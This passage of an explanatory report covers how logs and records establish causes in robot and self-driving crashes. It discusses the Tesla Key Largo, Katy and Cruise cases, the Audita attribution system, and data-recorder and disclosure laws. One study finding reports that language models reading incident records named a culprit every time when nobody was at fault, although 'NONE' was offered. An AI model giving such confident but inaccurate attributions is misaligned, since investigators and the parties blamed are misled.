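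The benchmark tested only the models' paths, but if a model like these logged "slowing for the pedestrian", an investigator would have good reason to doubt that explanation. The entry would be reasonable evidence that the model had registered a pedestrian, but much weaker evidence that it slowed because of her. To test the explanation, the investigator could remove her from the recorded images, run the model again and see whether it still slowed. If the model's output varies from run to run, the investigator would need to run it many times on both the original and the edited images.

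Getting from a log to a cause also takes access to the model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe three parties investigating a financial assistant that steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The model's provider can examine its training data and internal workings. The firm that uses the assistant can re-run only the parts it controls. An outside regulator may have to build an imitation of the model and draw less certain conclusions from that. A city investigating a delivery robot would often have the same limited access as the regulator.

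### Dividing responsibility among several machines

A delivery robot's planner, remote operator and brakes may come from three companies, and in a warehouse dozens of machines send each other commands. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) presents a system for establishing which parties contributed to an accident. Each party signs its messages and lists the earlier messages it was acting on, and a recorder seals them in a record that outsiders can check.

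After an incident, the operator first defines the harmful outcome, such as a robot coming too close to a worker. Audita then discards any command whose effect never reached that outcome, like the operator's late "go" at the kerb. It grades the remaining commands by Halpern's 2015 definition, and also grades omissions, such as a stop command that a supervisor should have sent. It then re-runs the event without each proposed cause and drops any whose removal does not change the outcome. Each party's report lists its duties, whether it breached them, its degree of responsibility from 0 to 1, and the harm. The report can therefore show that a party breached a duty without causing the harm.

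Du and Chen tested Audita on over 1,000 simulated incidents, whose structures came from 42 public records of robot accidents. It identified the correct responsibilities every time in the five main types of incident. They defined the correct responsibilities with the same theory of causation that Audita uses, so the perfect score shows that the program applies the theory reliably, but not whether a court would agree with it. A more informative test used 300 accidents that nobody had caused. Audita blamed no one, while language models asked to read the record named a culprit every time, even though the prompt offered "NONE" as an answer.

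Much of Audita's accuracy comes from replay. On a separate set of 184 logs from teams of language models, which nobody could re-run, a reduced version of Audita found the responsible party 40.8 per cent of the time. The language models that only read the logs did so 41 to 51 per cent of the time.

Signing the messages protects against forgery, but it does not stop an insider from misusing its own genuine commands. Du and Chen simulated 600 attacks in which one party arranged its commands so that an innocent party's normal action would trigger the harm. The innocent party was a real cause of the harm every time, but Audita never found it culpable because it had not breached any duty. Audita identified the attacker instead.

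Audita also does not capture influence that bypasses the recorded messages. When the researchers moved 31 per cent of the coordination outside those messages, about 0.16 of the responsibility disappeared from the results. They have not tested the system on physical robots, where an exact re-run is much harder than in a simulator.

The verdicts also depend heavily on the list of duties, so whoever writes that list decides much of the outcome before any accident happens. When Du and Chen changed the standard of conduct but kept the causal facts the same, the finding of culpability flipped in 69.8 per cent of cases.

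### Who, and why

Aviation accident investigators have long objected to making blame the aim of an investigation, and under the international rules for aircraft accidents the purpose is to prevent future ones. The NTSB says it is seeking the probable cause of the Santa Monica crash so that it can issue safety recommendations. Koopman writes of the same crash that blaming the child would seldom improve safety, even if a court agreed.

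An investigation may stop too early, once it has identified a person. In the Austin school bus case, it could easily stop at the remote agent who answered "No", without explaining why a single answer could lift the prohibition.

Du and Chen could reply that people who have to pay for an injury need to know who caused it, and that they offer Audita to inform legal judgment, not replace it. They also report that repairs guided by its verdicts prevented 2.4 times as much harm as random repairs with the same budget. Random repair is a low standard, though, and repairs chosen by an experienced accident investigator would be a better comparison.

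If the operator defines the outcome as any contact with a moving robot, the late braking in the worked collision is a breach but not a cause, because prompt braking would not have prevented the contact. If the outcome is contact at more than 0.5 m/s, the late braking is a cause. Under either definition, an audit of this kind would probably miss the 1.0 m threshold, because Audita looks for causes among the messages that the parties sent or should have sent, and an engineer set the threshold long before the collision.

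## What have logs settled in real disputes?

An investigator with a complete log can calculate whether a breach caused a collision. But in real disputes, the data may be missing for years, or a company may show officials only part of it.

### Benavides v. Tesla: a log recovered after five years

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S towards a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida. He was using Autopilot, which steers the car and controls its speed under the driver's supervision. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through the junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, killing her and badly injuring him. Angulo and Benavides Leon's family sued Tesla, claiming that Autopilot was defective. Tesla answered that McGee was fully to blame, because the law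 and the owner's manual made him responsible for driving.

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) describes what normally happens to the data after such a crash. The car's computer packs the relevant data into a file called a snapshot, compresses it and sends it to Tesla. Tesla's system unpacks the snapshot, spreads the files across its servers and indexes them by ID numbers for the computer and the trip. Tesla can use these files to make an augmented video showing what the car's software was detecting and planning.

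All of this seems to have worked in Key Largo, although establishing that took more than five years. According to Thadani and Siddiqui's *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, the car uploaded its snapshot immediately after the crash, and Tesla's servers sent back an automatic confirmation. The car then "unlinked" its own copy, as Teslas routinely did. Unlinking a file marks it for deletion but leaves the contents in place until the computer overwrites them.

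About two months later, Corporal David Riso of the Florida Highway Patrol took two of the car's computers to a Tesla service centre. One of them, the Autopilot computer, held the unlinked snapshot. A technician copied some data onto a thumb drive and told Riso that the data was corrupted. The technician later testified that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer, but Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence that the computer had transmitted data during the visit. Switching on the computer can start automatic processes, such as software updates, that can overwrite unlinked files.

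The plaintiffs asked Tesla for the crash data in May 2023. Tesla found the forward camera video and some diagnostic logs but no snapshot under either index number. It concluded that the car had never sent one, and told the plaintiffs and the court that it had nothing more. In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained both computers from the highway patrol and turned to a hacker known online as greentheonly, who had spent years taking Autopilot computers apart. Tesla proposed switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it held. The hacker refused and worked from a forensic copy, an exact duplicate of the computer's memory. Within minutes he found both the data marked for deletion and Tesla's confirmation that it had received the upload.

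Tesla then accepted that the snapshot had been on its servers all along. Its lawyer, Joel Smith, called the company's handling of the data "clumsy" but denied any impropriety, while a lawyer for the plaintiffs called it intentional. But testimony from a member of Tesla's Autopilot team suggested that someone at the company had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the central copy. Perhaps someone removed only the index entry, leaving the files on the servers, where a search by index number would miss them. Judge Beth Bloom did not find "sufficient evidence" that Tesla had withheld the data intentionally, but she ordered it to reimburse the plaintiffs for the cost of retrieving them.

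The confirmation saved on the car revealed Tesla's mistake. If the car had also sent a fingerprint of the snapshot to an insurer on the night of the crash, the insurer would have had evidence in 2019 that the snapshot existed.

### What the Tesla snapshot showed

The plaintiffs' augmented video shows the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and, in a later frame, a pedestrian about 116 feet ahead. At 62 mph, or 91 feet per second, the car was 1.9 and 1.3 seconds from impact at those points. Its planned path ran through the parked Tahoe.

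Smith told the jury that the data were "amazingly helpful" to Tesla because they proved that McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching the road. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Brett Schreiber, argued that they showed the car had failed to warn him that the road was ending.

Both arguments can be checked with arithmetic. If the car could brake at 8 m/s², as in the Santa Monica comparison, it would need about 157 feet to stop from 62 mph. A driver who took 1.5 seconds to respond to a warning would travel another 136 feet before braking.

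| Event | Distance (ft) | Time to impact (s) | If the car brakes at once | If the driver brakes 1.5 s later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junction is in clear view | 1,000 | 11.0 | Stops | Stops |
| Radar detects the Tahoe, according to the plaintiffs | 350 | 3.8 | Stops | Stops |
| Video shows a vehicle detected | 170 | 1.9 | Stops with about 12 ft to spare | Hits at 55 mph |
| Video shows a pedestrian detected | 116 | 1.3 | Hits at 32 mph | Hits at 62 mph |

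Smith was right about an attentive driver, but the best evidence for his point is the 1,000-foot view, which McGee acknowledged. A driver who noticed the Tahoe only at the moment the video shows the car detecting it would have hit it at close to full speed.

Schreiber's argument depends on either automatic braking at about 170 feet or a much earlier warning. At 170 feet, a quarter-second delay in braking would have turned the stop into a 16 mph impact. The plaintiffs' engineering expert, Alan Moore, never concluded that the emergency brakes should have triggered. The 350-foot figure comes from the plaintiffs' reading of radar data in other logs. That distance would have left time for a warning, but a radar echo from a stationary object is not enough to identify a hazard, because signs and bridges also return echoes.

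By June 2025 the two sides agreed on much of what the car did. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), the car detected a stop sign, the road's edge, the pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it sounded no alert and never engaged its emergency brakes. About 1.65 seconds before impact, Autopilot aborted with a visual alert but without a stated reason. The plaintiffs said Tesla had earlier claimed that Autopilot was not engaged before the crash, but the court recorded no dispute that it was engaged "to some degree".

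The parties still disputed how far Autopilot was engaged. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph on that road, but McGee had raised its speed to 62 mph by pressing the accelerator lightly. About 66 seconds before the crash, the car displayed an alert that its cruise control would not brake. The two sides disagreed about whether pressing the pedal had also disabled the automatic emergency brakes. At 45 mph, the same hard braking would have stopped the car in 83 feet, so it would have stopped in time if it had braked when it detected the pedestrian.

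The car's records also covered the months before the crash, which bore on whether Tesla should have expected a crash like this. In three months McGee had collected 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving. He frequently responded by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and continuing with Autopilot. The plaintiffs' experts argued that he had become complacent and confused about what Autopilot could do. One of them, Missy Cummings, conceded that he might have been distracted by his phone even without it. Engineers can replay a braking system with one thing changed, but they have no such test for how McGee would have driven over those three months without Autopilot.

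In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent liable and responsible for $243 million in damages. The snapshot established what the car had detected and how it responded. Tesla's share of the liability also depended on what the jurors thought the company should have built and on whom they believed. A person familiar with the company's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute over the missing data had probably affected the verdict significantly. In its request for a new trial, Tesla called that dispute an "irrelevant issue".

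Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026 and wrote that the trial evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. In July the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), an advocacy group, filed a brief urging reversal. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida, Alabama and Georgia did the same. The states also asked the court to cut the $200 million punitive award to three times the compensatory damages if it leaves Tesla liable. The appeal was undecided on 17 September, when *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reported on the plaintiffs' reply.

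Such a recovery may no longer be possible. Greentheonly told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has been tightening its controls on crash data and that he could not extract the data from a car that crashed today.

### Katy, Texas: a log against the driver's account

On 19 June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house, killing Martha Avila, who was inside. The driver, Michael Butler, told police that the self-driving software was on (Associated Press, 2026). Local authorities initially reported that the car's assistance system was engaged, according to Engadget's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*. The software, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver remains fully responsible.

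Within days, Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, gave a different account on social media. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes him as writing that the driver had overridden the software by pressing the accelerator all the way down, that the car reached 73 mph, and that the pedal was still down after the crash.

The preliminary findings in the NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), published on 15 July, match the main points. Butler had engaged the software, then overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100 per cent, and the car was travelling at more than 70 mph when it crashed. The speed limit was 30 mph. The car went straight on at a junction where the street ended and through traffic had to turn right.

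Given these findings, Butler's statement could be true and still misleading. He had switched on the software, but his foot was controlling the speed. In Key Largo too, knowing that the system was on was not enough to show what was controlling the car, because a light press on the accelerator raised the speed while the car kept steering itself. A useful log has to record separately what was controlling the steering, the accelerator and the brakes.

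The local news site Covering Katy wrote that the NTSB had independently corroborated what Tesla said. The corroboration is independent in that a public agency reviewed the evidence, but the agency's figures come from electronic data recovered from the same car, so a faulty pedal sensor could have misled both Tesla and the NTSB. Tesla is also a party to the investigation.

Counting frames of security camera footage, as in the delivery robot example, could test the recorded speed but not the pedal position. A Model 3 is about 4.7 m long, so in footage shot at 30 frames a second it travels its own length in about four frames at 73 mph and about ten at 30 mph.

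The speed also rules out a brief tap on the accelerator. If the car was doing 30 mph when Butler pressed the pedal, reaching 70 mph would have taken 2.2 seconds and 50 m even at 8 m/s², which is close to the limit of ordinary tyres. At 5 m/s², it would have taken 3.6 seconds and 80 m.

None of this establishes why he pressed the pedal. He may have mistaken it for the brake. NHTSA concluded that most of the Toyota drivers it studied had done so. A driver who makes that mistake may press harder when the car fails to slow, which would explain both the 100 per cent reading and a pedal still down after the impact. A seizure, a trapped object or a deliberate act could produce the same readings. According to the police report, he was not drunk.

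Other records could help explain why the accelerator was pressed. The brake signal would help because a driver whose accelerator is trapped usually brakes as well, as happened in the Toyota floor-mat case. Medical records and any video from inside the car could also help. The software's planned speed in the seconds before the override might show whether the car had slowed or hesitated in a way that prompted him to press the pedal. The NTSB's preliminary account covers none of these, and the agency has not yet determined a probable cause. NHTSA has opened its own investigation.

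Prosecutors charged Butler with manslaughter on 1 July, two weeks before the NTSB published its findings. In Texas that charge requires proof that he was reckless, which depends on why the pedal was pressed. The log weakens the claim that the software drove the car into the house, but it can't prove his state of mind.

### Cruise: a log shown in part

On the night of 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing a street in San Francisco against the pedestrian signal when a Nissan hit her and threw her into the next lane. A driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, then hit her, stopped, and set off again, dragging her about 20 feet.

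Cruise later hired Quinn Emanuel, a law firm, to examine what the company had told officials, and Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to examine why the car had moved. Cruise (2024) filed both firms' reports with the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses taxi services. Exponent combined the car's logs and video to produce a detailed timeline.

| Seconds from the taxi's impact | Event |
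|---|---|
| −2.9 | Nissan hits the woman at about 21.7 mph; the taxi is doing 17.6 mph in the next lane |
| −0.78 | She lands in the taxi's lane |
| −0.3 | Software classifies her correctly for the last time |
| −0.25 | Software sends braking and steering commands |
| 0 | Taxi's front bumper hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | Taxi stops |
| 1.83 | Taxi starts moving again, reaching 7.7 mph |
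| 3.8 | Traction control reacts as her body resists the movement |
| 5.8 | Wheel-speed mismatch triggers an immediate stop |
| 8.8 | Taxi comes to its final stop |

The second movement was a built-in manoeuvre. After a collision, the software estimated the severity and chose a response, which could be an emergency stop or, in less serious cases, pulling over to the outermost lane. The estimate depended on which side of the car had been hit. Just before impact the woman was lying face down, and the laser scanners could pick up only her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The software therefore recorded a frontal impact as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over.

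The car was already in the outermost lane, but the stored map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not accept the spot as a place to stop. Exponent calls the side-impact error the root cause and the map error a contributing factor. According to Exponent, the car would have made an emergency stop if the software had located the impact correctly, and would probably have stayed where it was if the map had been correct. Each error therefore seems to be a but-for cause of the dragging.

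The failure to keep classifying her as a pedestrian does not pass that test, because the software treated every object other than a vehicle like a pedestrian when choosing how to respond to a collision.

The data also contained signs that something was under the car. The software briefly detected the woman's legs, and her body resisted the car's movement enough to activate the traction control, but the software did not recognise that a person was there. The car stopped because its left rear wheel was turning differently from the others, which the software treated as a malfunction.

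Exponent was more lenient about the first impact. The taxi could have avoided hitting her only by braking as soon as she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact. It started braking about half a second after she landed. Braking sooner might have made the impact less severe, but Exponent did not calculate by how much. The software had tracked both the woman and the Nissan, and their predicted paths were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for how a collision might affect the adjacent lane. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too, but that an attentive one would not have driven on without checking.

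The timeline does not separate the injuries caused by the Nissan, the taxi's wheel and the dragging. It also comes from Exponent, a firm that Cruise paid, which relied on Cruise's data and says it cannot guarantee that the data is complete. Stanford CIS (2024), a law-school research centre, pointed out that the published version is heavily redacted. Much of the description of how the software graded collisions is missing, so outsiders can follow the sequence of events but cannot check the rules the software used.

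### What Cruise told officials

By the next morning, Cruise's leaders and more than 100 of its employees knew about the dragging. A contractor at the scene had noticed a trail of blood and taken photographs. The car's full recording, 45 seconds of video from nine cameras, was ready at 2:14 a.m., but the company's system didn't notify staff until 6:28 a.m., when it had processed the rest of the car's data. In the meantime, Cruise showed journalists a clip that ended just before its own car hit the woman.

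On 3 October Cruise briefed officials in a series of meetings. Its staff did not mention the dragging because they planned to play the full video and let it "speak for itself". In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing all of the video clearly. NHTSA received a copy later that day, but its *Consent Order* records that Cruise left the dragging out of the written report it filed afterwards and out of its ten-day report on 11 October. Cruise first described the dragging in a report on 3 November, a month after the accident.

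California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October. It said that Cruise had not shown it the car's second movement and that it had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise's employees remember playing, or trying to play, the full video for officials on a call the day after the crash. The car's movements are known to within hundredths of a second, but nobody recorded what officials saw on that call, and an internal forensic review could not determine which video they had been shown.

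Cruise's employees say the California Public Utilities Commission declined an offer to see the full video. But in a declaration filed with the commission, a member of its staff stated under penalty of perjury that Cruise never offered the video unprompted and supplied it on 19 October in response to a data request. Claims Journal (2024) reported that Cruise settled for $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days it had withheld information.

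In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million and to report regularly on its software updates and traffic violations. In November it admitted giving the agency a false record, paid a $500,000 federal criminal fine and entered a three-year deferred prosecution agreement that lets prosecutors pursue the charge if the company breaks the terms. According to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, the offence includes an intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation.

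That is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's finding, ten months earlier, that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators. The two concern different conduct, at least in part, because Cruise's summary applies Quinn Emanuel's finding to the oral briefings, while the criminal charge concerned the written record. Quinn Emanuel was also working for Cruise and General Motors, and interviewed no regulators. It blamed poor leadership, an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators and a fixation on correcting early reports that the Cruise car had caused the accident.

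The role of Cruise's remote staff is also unclear. Fortune (2024) reported that Quinn Emanuel's internal investigation could not establish exactly what they saw that evening. In notes from a company interview days later, one recalled that "you could see and hear the bumps", and another recalled seeing the car already pulling over. By the time Quinn Emanuel learned of these accounts, Cruise had carried out mass lay-offs. One of the two declined to be interviewed and the other did not reply. The public findings on the Waymo school-bus case also don't establish what remote staff saw.

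### Xinjiang: video without a log

In June 2026, a humanoid robot kicked a child in Xinjiang, in north-western China. Reports differ on whether someone was operating it remotely, and no log from the robot is public.

Video of such an event can show how close the child was, how fast the leg moved, and whether anyone tried to stop the robot. It is much weaker evidence of who was in control, because the same kick could come from an operator's command or from the robot's software.

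Footage of someone nearby holding a controller would be weak evidence that a robot was remotely operated, since staff who supervise a self-operating robot often carry one to stop it. Suppose such a person would be visible in 80 per cent of videos of remotely operated robots and 60 per cent of videos of robots acting on their own. If an investigator initially thought the two equally likely, seeing the controller would raise the probability of remote operation only to 57 per cent. Timing would be stronger evidence. If the person's thumb moved a fifth of a second before each of ten changes in the robot's direction, coincidence would be very unlikely.

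"Remotely operated" can also mean several things. The operator of a walking humanoid often sends only a direction and a speed, and balancing software places the feet. If the robot stumbled, a quick step to recover its balance could hit a child and look like a kick. An operator might also press a button that starts a recorded routine, such as a martial-arts display, which then plays through no matter who is in front of the robot. In both cases a person was operating the robot but may not have chosen the movement that hurt the child.

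Witnesses have trouble answering the same question. A bystander can report that nobody seemed to be controlling the robot, but the operator could have been in another room or another city. The operator knows which button they pressed but has an interest in blaming the software, and the maker has an interest in blaming the operator. To distinguish between these explanations, a log would need to record the operator's commands, the name of any routine that was running, and the balancing software's commands to each leg.

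### Libya: a disputed claim about autonomous attack

The best-known claim that a robot attacked people on its own has even less evidence behind it. It concerns the Kargu-2, a small drone made by the Turkish company STM that carries an explosive charge and dives at its target. In a 2021 report, the United Nations Panel of Experts on Libya said that drones and autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2 had hunted down retreating forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar in 2020, and that these weapons were programmed to attack without needing a data connection to an operator.

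The company denied this. Its chief executive said that the drone cannot select and attack a target unless an operator pushes a button.

The panel's wording is less definite than many headlines suggested. The panel mentions remotely piloted drones and autonomous weapons together, so it does not establish which kind carried out any particular attack. A weapon programmed to attack without a connection may still have been connected to its operators throughout. The panel also does not identify anyone killed by a Kargu-2 that was operating on its own.

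The two accounts might describe the same attack. Suppose an operator picks out a truck on the screen and pushes the button, the radio link fails, and the drone follows the truck by itself and hits it. STM could truthfully say that an operator ordered the attack, and the panel that the weapon needed no connection to complete it. The important disagreement is whether a person or the software chose the target, and whether a person could still have called off the attack.

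Wreckage can prove that a Kargu-2 was there, and its markings may help to trace the supplier. It is unlikely to show whether the drone was operating autonomously or under an operator's control, because the explosion may destroy its memory. A survivor would probably see the same dive in either case. A failure to detect radio signals would be weak evidence of autonomy, since jamming or distance might also explain it.

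The maker's denial is about the drone's design, so it is only indirect evidence about a particular flight. To test the denial, investigators would need attestation of the software on that drone. The most useful record would probably be in the operator's control station on the ground, if it stored the video feed and the times when someone selected a target and sent the last command. The forces that launched the drones would be the most likely to have that record.

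## Who must keep the records, and who can obtain them?

No court is likely to make the forces that launched the Kargu-2 drones in Libya hand over their records. But in civilian disputes, the law can require a manufacturer to record certain data and require whoever holds the data to disclose it. Both duties are much more developed for cars than for other robots.

### Cars in the United States

Federal law does not require American carmakers to install event data recorders, but any recorder in a light vehicle must meet a regulation called Part 563. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026), its latest amendment, cites an estimate that over 99 per cent of vehicles have one. The recorder saves the car's speed, the accelerator position and whether the brake was on, twice a second for the five seconds before a crash. It also saves seat-belt and airbag data. If an airbag deploys, the recorder must lock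 the data.

NHTSA found that five seconds of recording was often too short for crashes at junctions and crashes where a car leaves the road. In the Key Largo crash, for example, the junction was in clear view 11 seconds before the impact, so a five-second recording would begin about six seconds after an attentive driver could have started to react. In December 2024 the agency raised the minimum to 20 seconds, with ten readings a second. The 2026 amendment delays that change, so that a quarter of each large maker's new vehicles must comply from September 2028 and all of them from September 2031.

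The two sides argued about cost. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, said the change needed only a little more memory, which is plausible, since seven measurements taken 200 times come to 1,400 values, or a few kilobytes. MEMA, the suppliers' association, said that if a crash cuts the power, the recorder still has to copy 20 seconds of data into permanent memory, which may require larger capacitors, a new housing and new crash tests. NHTSA agreed that more time was needed and estimated that the delay would save the industry between $36 million and $90 million.

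Even the longer recording would not show whether a person or software was driving, because the required data include nothing about automation or objects the car detected. A group from IEEE asked the agency to adopt IEEE 1616.1, which distinguishes human from machine control, but the amendment changes only the timetable. SAE's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021) is a voluntary alternative, and it notes that an automated system may be "the only witness of a collision event".

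A separate order, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01*, took effect in June 2025. The companies it names must report certain crashes to the agency if a vehicle's automated system was on at any time in the 30 seconds beforehand. They must report the more serious crashes within five days of learning of them, and other crashes of automated vehicles monthly. In May 2026 the agency asked for approval to continue collecting the reports.

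The order requires a report, not a recording, so the report's value depends on the company that writes it. Cruise filed its misleading reports about the dragging in San Francisco under an earlier version of this order. Reports can also be wrong without any intent to mislead. NHTSA says that companies have reported driver assistance as automated driving and the reverse, and an investigator would want to rely on that distinction.

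### Automated cars under UN and Chinese rules

The EU, Japan and Britain apply vehicle regulations that governments negotiate at the United Nations. UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on a motorway without the driver's constant attention. The text, as reproduced by MarkLines, requires these systems to have a dedicated recorder and not to switch on unless it is working.

The recorder logs events such as the system switching on or off, asking the driver to take over, or starting an emergency manoeuvre. Each entry includes the date, the time accurate to one second and, where appropriate, the reason. An investigator must also be able to identify the software version present at the time. Regulators treat 2,500 entries as equivalent to six months of use, or about 14 a day. After that, new entries replace the oldest.

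This list records who was in control and which software was running, neither of which the American recorder captures. For a crash like the one in Katy, it would show when the driver overrode the system, but not why he pressed the accelerator. It contains no images, distances or planned paths. Its times are accurate only to a second, so it could not show that a car braked 0.4 seconds late.

The newer UN rules go further. Governments adopted them in June 2026 in two versions, one for each of two international agreements. Regulation 185, the version for countries that apply UN regulations directly, requires cars to store safety-relevant data and make them available for oversight (UN News, 2026). It was not yet in force in early December. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries on 30 July, and the regulation will count as adopted after six months, around the end of January 2027, unless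 more than a fifth of them object. The United States and China do not apply UN regulations directly, so they would have to write the other version into their own rules.

Chen and Hynd (2025), in *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, advised the British government on what such a recorder should hold. They explain that an ordinary crash recorder typically saves data only when a crash is severe enough to deploy the airbags, so it may record nothing when a car hits a pedestrian or a cyclist. The new recorder should also cover less severe collisions, and it stores a detailed series of measurements around each trigger as well as the list of events. An April correction to the draft regulation, listed on the regulatory document site GlobalAutoRegs (2026), makes camera images mandatory from seven seconds before a trigger to seven seconds after it.

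In the Cruise accident, a 14-second recording triggered by the taxi's impact would have included the Nissan hitting the woman 2.9 seconds earlier and most of the dragging, but it would have ended 1.8 seconds before the taxi finally stopped. In the Austin school bus cases, there would probably have been no recording, because a car that drives past a stop arm without hitting anyone or braking hard does not trigger one.

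More sensitive triggers would catch more of these events, but OICA and CLEPA, the carmakers' and suppliers' associations, objected in *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026) that a sudden-deceleration trigger would fire too often for a truck to store the results for several months. The choice of trigger also depends on the recorder's purpose. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN working party said the aim was to monitor safety and to identify when the automated system was in control. The data could also be used to settle liability, but that was not the goal.

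Since 1 January 2026, China has required data recorders in new models of car, bus and truck with automated driving, under the State Administration for Market Regulation's *GB 44497-2024* (2024). The simpler type of recorder, which only cars and light goods vehicles may use, saves data when the car has an impact or when the software requests braking harder than 5 m/s². Buses and heavier trucks need a recorder that runs continuously while the automated system is on. Only a continuous recorder would have captured a violation like those in Austin, with no impact or hard braking. Both types store the data on the vehicle, so the maker's servers are not the only source.

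### Robots that are not cars

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, comes closest to imposing a general record-keeping duty on robots. It covers factory arms, warehouse vehicles and pavement delivery robots. A machine must be able to identify the software it needs to operate safely and must collect evidence of any intervention in that software. A log of these interventions, and of the versions of safety software installed after sale, must remain available for five years after each upload.

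Machines with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with some autonomy must also record data on the decisions of their software-based safety systems and keep it for one year. It is debatable whether "self-evolving" covers a neural network that learned its behaviour in the factory but no longer changes.

For the delivery robot, these records would show which safety software was installed on the day of an accident, but they might not show what the robot decided. If the 1.0 m rule is ordinary planner code and the maker relies on a separate laser scanner as the safety system, the recording duty covers the scanner's decisions but not the planner's. The Regulation also doesn't require a record of who was in control, so the records might not show whether an employee was steering the Tallinn robot.

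The EU's AI Act has its own logging rules, but they don't yet apply. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically over their lifetime, including events that help to identify risks. Articles 19 and 26 require the companies that supply and use these systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists directly, such as some biometric identification, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

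Few robots may be affected even then. The Act already left cars and aircraft to their own safety laws, and the Omnibus negotiators agreed to do much the same with machinery, whose AI requirements are to come through the Machinery Regulation. Article 12 applies more clearly to surgical robots, which are medical devices. The article also sets no recording rate and lists no sensors, so one maker could comply by storing camera images and another by storing only error codes.

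| Rule | Applies from | What the machine or company must store | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Part 563 | In force | Speed, accelerator, brake, belts and airbags | Locked after airbag deployment |
| UN Regulation 157 | In force | List of control events, with software version | About six months |
| UN Regulation 185 | Expected January 2027 | Control events, measurements and images around triggers | Several months |
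| China's GB 44497-2024 | January 2026 | Data around triggers, or continuous data | Until overwritten, unless locked |
| EU Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 | Safety software versions; some safety decisions | Five years; one year |
| EU AI Act | December 2027 or August 2028 | Events relevant to risk | At least six months |

A pavement robot in Arizona, a warehouse robot in Ohio and a humanoid in a Californian home all fall outside every rule in the table. So does a self-driving heavy truck in the United States, because Part 563 covers only vehicles up to about 3.9 tonnes, although NHTSA's reporting order still covers the truck's crashes. In Europe, the Machinery Regulation excludes weapons and many household appliances, and a home robot's maker might argue that it is an appliance. For these machines, recorders such as the ethical black box remain voluntary.

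Local governments have filled some of the gap. Since May 2026, the Chinese city of Yantai has required crash data to be preserved for low-speed driverless vehicles, including delivery and security machines, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide. China's humanoid robots instead have a national identity scheme, which uses the 29-character codes that Zhou described. If the robot that kicked a child in Xinjiang had a code, the family could use it to identify the manufacturer and owner, which a claimant needs to do first. China's recorder standard would not help them further because it applies only to road vehicles.

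### Obtaining a log in Europe

An injured person may be unable to obtain a record even if it exists. Logs under the Machinery Regulation, for example, are kept "exclusively" to demonstrate conformity when a national authority gives reasons for asking. That law gives an injured pedestrian no right to them.

Her position is stronger under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for injuries from defective products without proof of negligence, and treats software as a product. It applies only to products that reach the market after that date, so the passengers hurt in Tallinn in October would have to rely on the older rules or on other grounds such as negligence.

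Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible can ask the court to order the maker to disclose relevant evidence "at its disposal". If the delivery robot hits her, a medical report and a shop's video of the collision may well be enough to obtain the robot's log. The court can also require the maker to present the evidence in an understandable form, which matters when a log consists largely of motor torque readings.

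If the maker refuses, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the robot was defective. Once a defect is established, the court also presumes that it caused the harm if the harm is of a kind typically consistent with the defect. The maker can rebut both presumptions. In the worked collision, the robot braked 0.4 seconds late but would have hit the woman even if it had braked at once. A maker that disclosed a log like this would be admitting the late braking, but the log would also be its best evidence that the delay did not cause the contact. If it withheld the log, it would risk a finding that the robot was defective and have little left with which to dispute causation.

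The case is harder if the log has been lost. If the robot overwrote its data after 30 days and the woman sued after 90, the maker can say that the log is no longer at its disposal. National courts will have to decide whether that counts as a failure to disclose. Even if it doesn't, a court must presume a defect if the product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent her kind of injury, and the Directive's preamble gives the example of a product without legally required means of logging. The court can also presume a defect or causation if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and she shows that the defect or the causal link is likely.

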